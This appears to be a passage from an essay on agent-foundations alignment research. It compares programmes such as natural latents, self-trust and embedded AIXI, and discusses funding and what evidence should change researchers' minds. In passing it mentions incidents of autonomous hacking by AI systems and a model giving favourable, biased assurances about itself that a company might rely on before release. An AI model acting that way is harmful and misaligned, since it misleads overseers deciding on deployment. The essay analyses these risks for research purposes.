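Developers have since built much more capable systems by enlarging neural networks, the case where Dewey thought the theory was least likely to apply. That supports his doubts about MIRI's programme more than his confidence in the alternative. Ngo cites recent incidents of autonomous hacking by AI systems as a reason to doubt that technical safety work has gone surprisingly well. Dewey expected that if a lack of basic theory was dangerous, some informative failures would come early. By his reasoning, investigators of each incident should ask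 whether a better account of reasoning or self-reference would have prevented it.

### Single decisions or learning first

Researchers who want theory first still have to choose where to begin. Wentworth and Demski debated this in the comments on *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*. Wentworth pictured the universe as a giant circuit and an agent as a finite piece of it that takes in information, calculates for a while and makes one decision. Demski preferred to picture an agent as a flow through a fluid. Starting from Demski's picture, theorists would first study learning over time and *robust delegation*, the problem of making a successor or later self that can be more capable but still serves the original goals.

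Demski doubted that an agent could act intelligently even once, barring a freak accident, unless learning or evolution had produced it. Standard game theory identifies stable combinations of strategies, but a real reasoner has to find one, and that takes learning. Demski also thought that an AI catastrophe would be a failure of delegation more than a failure to make one decision well.

Wentworth accepted that delegation was central but thought it was the wrong problem to tackle first. People worked out what cats want, and what they can and can't learn, long before they knew anything about evolution, even though explaining how cats came to pursue goals requires studying it. A cat also learns only a limited amount in its life, so a theory of what happens after endless learning doesn't describe it well. Once researchers had a theory of good single decisions, they could ask which processes produce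 agents that make them.

Demski answered that this overstated the case. Cats don't get everything right the first time, and Wentworth's own analysis of single-celled organisms resembled gradual improvement more than the calculation of a best choice. The deep learning systems of 2019 were less generally intelligent than cats, and Demski thought the theory of learning would explain more of that gap than the theory of single decisions. Demski also thought easy discoveries were more likely to be found in the theory of learning, because theorists had studied single decisions much more.

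Demski admitted that theories of learning tend to avoid finite problems. Logical induction, for example, gives guarantees without specifying when they will hold. For that reason, Demski had sometimes called the single decision a harder case than learning. Demski didn't think Wentworth was making a mistake, and encouraged Wentworth to continue if the work was making progress.

Supporters of either view of self-modelling could take either side in this debate. The experiments on language models favour Demski on one point. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to predict itself also changed its behaviour, an effect that a theory starting with a finished decision-maker would leave out.

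### The state of the programmes in 2025 and 2026

Wentworth and David Lorell have built their theory around *natural latents*. A natural latent is information that you can recover from many separate parts of a system, and that accounts for what those parts have in common. For example, you can estimate the temperature of a gas from any small region, and once you know it, measuring one region adds almost nothing to what you know about a distant one. Collisions between molecules soon scramble nearly all other information about the gas, so a person and a superintelligence would both have to predict its behaviour from its energy, volume and number of molecules.

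According to *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), natural latents basically solved the theory's earlier trouble with approximation, and the next task was to close the gap between theory and practice. *The Plan − 2025 Update* reports that by the end of 2025 Wentworth and Lorell were looking for the next "foothold" and didn't know what it would be. Their theory identifies the information that a summary needs, but not the best way to represent it or the laws that connect its parts. They know even less about how a network comes to represent patterns in its data. None of the bottlenecks they list concerns a map that appears in its own territory, which Wentworth in 2019 had called the biggest barrier. The prediction that a theory of ordinary maps will handle that case is still untested.

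Some readers of the 2025 update doubted that the theory was on the right track. One complained that it generalized from too few examples, and suspected that concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that has them. If that is right, an AI's concept of itself may also differ from one design to another. Robert Adragna, who studied the theory during a research fellowship, asks which of the huge number of available natural latents an AI would learn. Twenty dogs, for instance, form more than a million different groups, and the members of each group share some information. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a survey of the field, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on these questions full time.

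The plan to read an AI's concepts would also require researchers to recognize its self-model. Rubin and colleagues trained linear probes that could very reliably detect a disturbance in a model's activations, but detecting a disturbance doesn't show which of the network's concepts, if any, refers to the network itself. To identify such a concept, researchers would have to find a candidate representation, change it, and check that the model's predictions about itself changed while its predictions about similar models stayed the same.

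Demski's research has moved closer to Wentworth's. *Condensation* (2025), Demski's review of the mathematician Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, notes that the theory's goals and methods resemble those of the work on natural latents. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski hopes for a formal account of agency and alignment that still works when an agent's concepts change, and says most of that hope comes from Eisenstat's theory. Demski, whom people usually cite for the special-problem view, is thus relying on a general theory of concepts, as Wentworth recommended.

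Demski's work on trust now also extends beyond an agent's trust in itself. According to a MATS profile, Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and more to a model of when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human scientific progress and the other AI progress. MATS also describes an agent's trust in itself as the simpler case, which Demski studies first to learn when people can justifiably trust AI. If the work succeeds, Demski expects it to produce advice for engineers who build language models.

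The Long-Term Future Fund supported the year and a half of AIXI research behind *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. Wyeth thinks theorists of embedded agency have set themselves a very difficult goal, because a complete theory would amount to a theory of how to design a superintelligence.

That would make success risky as well as difficult. One of Ngo's readers saw a tension between warning against more capable AI and praising scientific progress, which could help companies build it. Ngo replied that their intuition was that basic theory favours alignment much more than other research does, but admitted that the essay left a deep gap on this point.

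Much of the field no longer has an institution to support it. MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013, turned to more engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020, and then made policy and communications its top priority. Demski (2024) reports in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that this last change eliminated the agent foundations team. An employee commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" for the ideas it had produced.

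Several former members joined a new organisation, AFFINE. According to a comment beneath MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, AFFINE received relatively small sums, and researchers were still likely to apply for grants separately. Demski has funding for 2026 and was seeking more for 2027. By comparison, FAR.AI (2026), another safety organisation, reported that funders committed more than $30 million to it in 2025. Its main supporters include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

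Ngo thinks this shift of effort was a mistake, and calls agent foundations the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific progress. A commenter who had contributed to one of the field's best-known results, on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, loved the field as mathematics and philosophy but saw little connection between it and the AI systems companies are now building.

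### What should change a researcher's mind

Errors in self-modelling can be an urgent problem even if they are an ordinary one. Developers could measure and correct a language model's favourable bias about itself, but the bias could do serious harm if a company relied on the model's assurances when deciding whether to release it.

A problem special to self-modelling may never arise in a trained system. The Löbian obstacle, for example, might not arise if trained systems judge themselves by their track record. Self-fulfilling forecasts are more likely to arise, because some training methods reward them.

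To get from "special" to "study it now", one has to show that the difficulty will arise in the systems people build, that ordinary testing won't catch it in time, and that theorists can make progress beforehand. To get from "ordinary" to "leave it to machine learning", one has to show that systems will improve at predicting themselves before anyone depends on those predictions. These are claims about particular systems and dates, so evidence could overturn each programme:

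| Programme | Finding that should make its supporters change course |
|---|---|
| Build a general theory of abstraction first | The theory works for gases and circuits but gives no help in choosing among several self-fulfilling forecasts |
| Leave self-modelling to machine learning | More capable models predict other systems better but themselves no better |
| Study self-reference and self-trust first | Ordinary testing preserves safeguards as well when AI systems modify themselves as when they modify other software |
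| Extend AIXI to embedded agents | Every version that can run on a real computer loses the guarantees that the oracle made possible |

Wentworth's programme also carries the risk that even a correct theory of abstraction might not give agents a practical way to build good self-models. This would follow if most large systems resemble some games with hidden information in which, as one reader of the original post recalled, finding a nearly optimal abstraction is at least as hard as nearly solving the whole game.

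In machine learning, the evidence so far is cautionary but not decisive. To settle the question, researchers would have to extend Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of weaker and stronger models to several generations and test how well each model predicts itself and others.

Supporters of work on self-trust could reasonably distrust a run of good results, because Dewey accepted that some failures appear only in very capable systems. But they would need to say in advance how capable a system must be for its success to count against their view. Otherwise, they could dismiss any good result for the same reason. Dewey said the evidence most likely to raise his estimate would be attempts to use a complete formal description to explain or fix problems in a real AI system.
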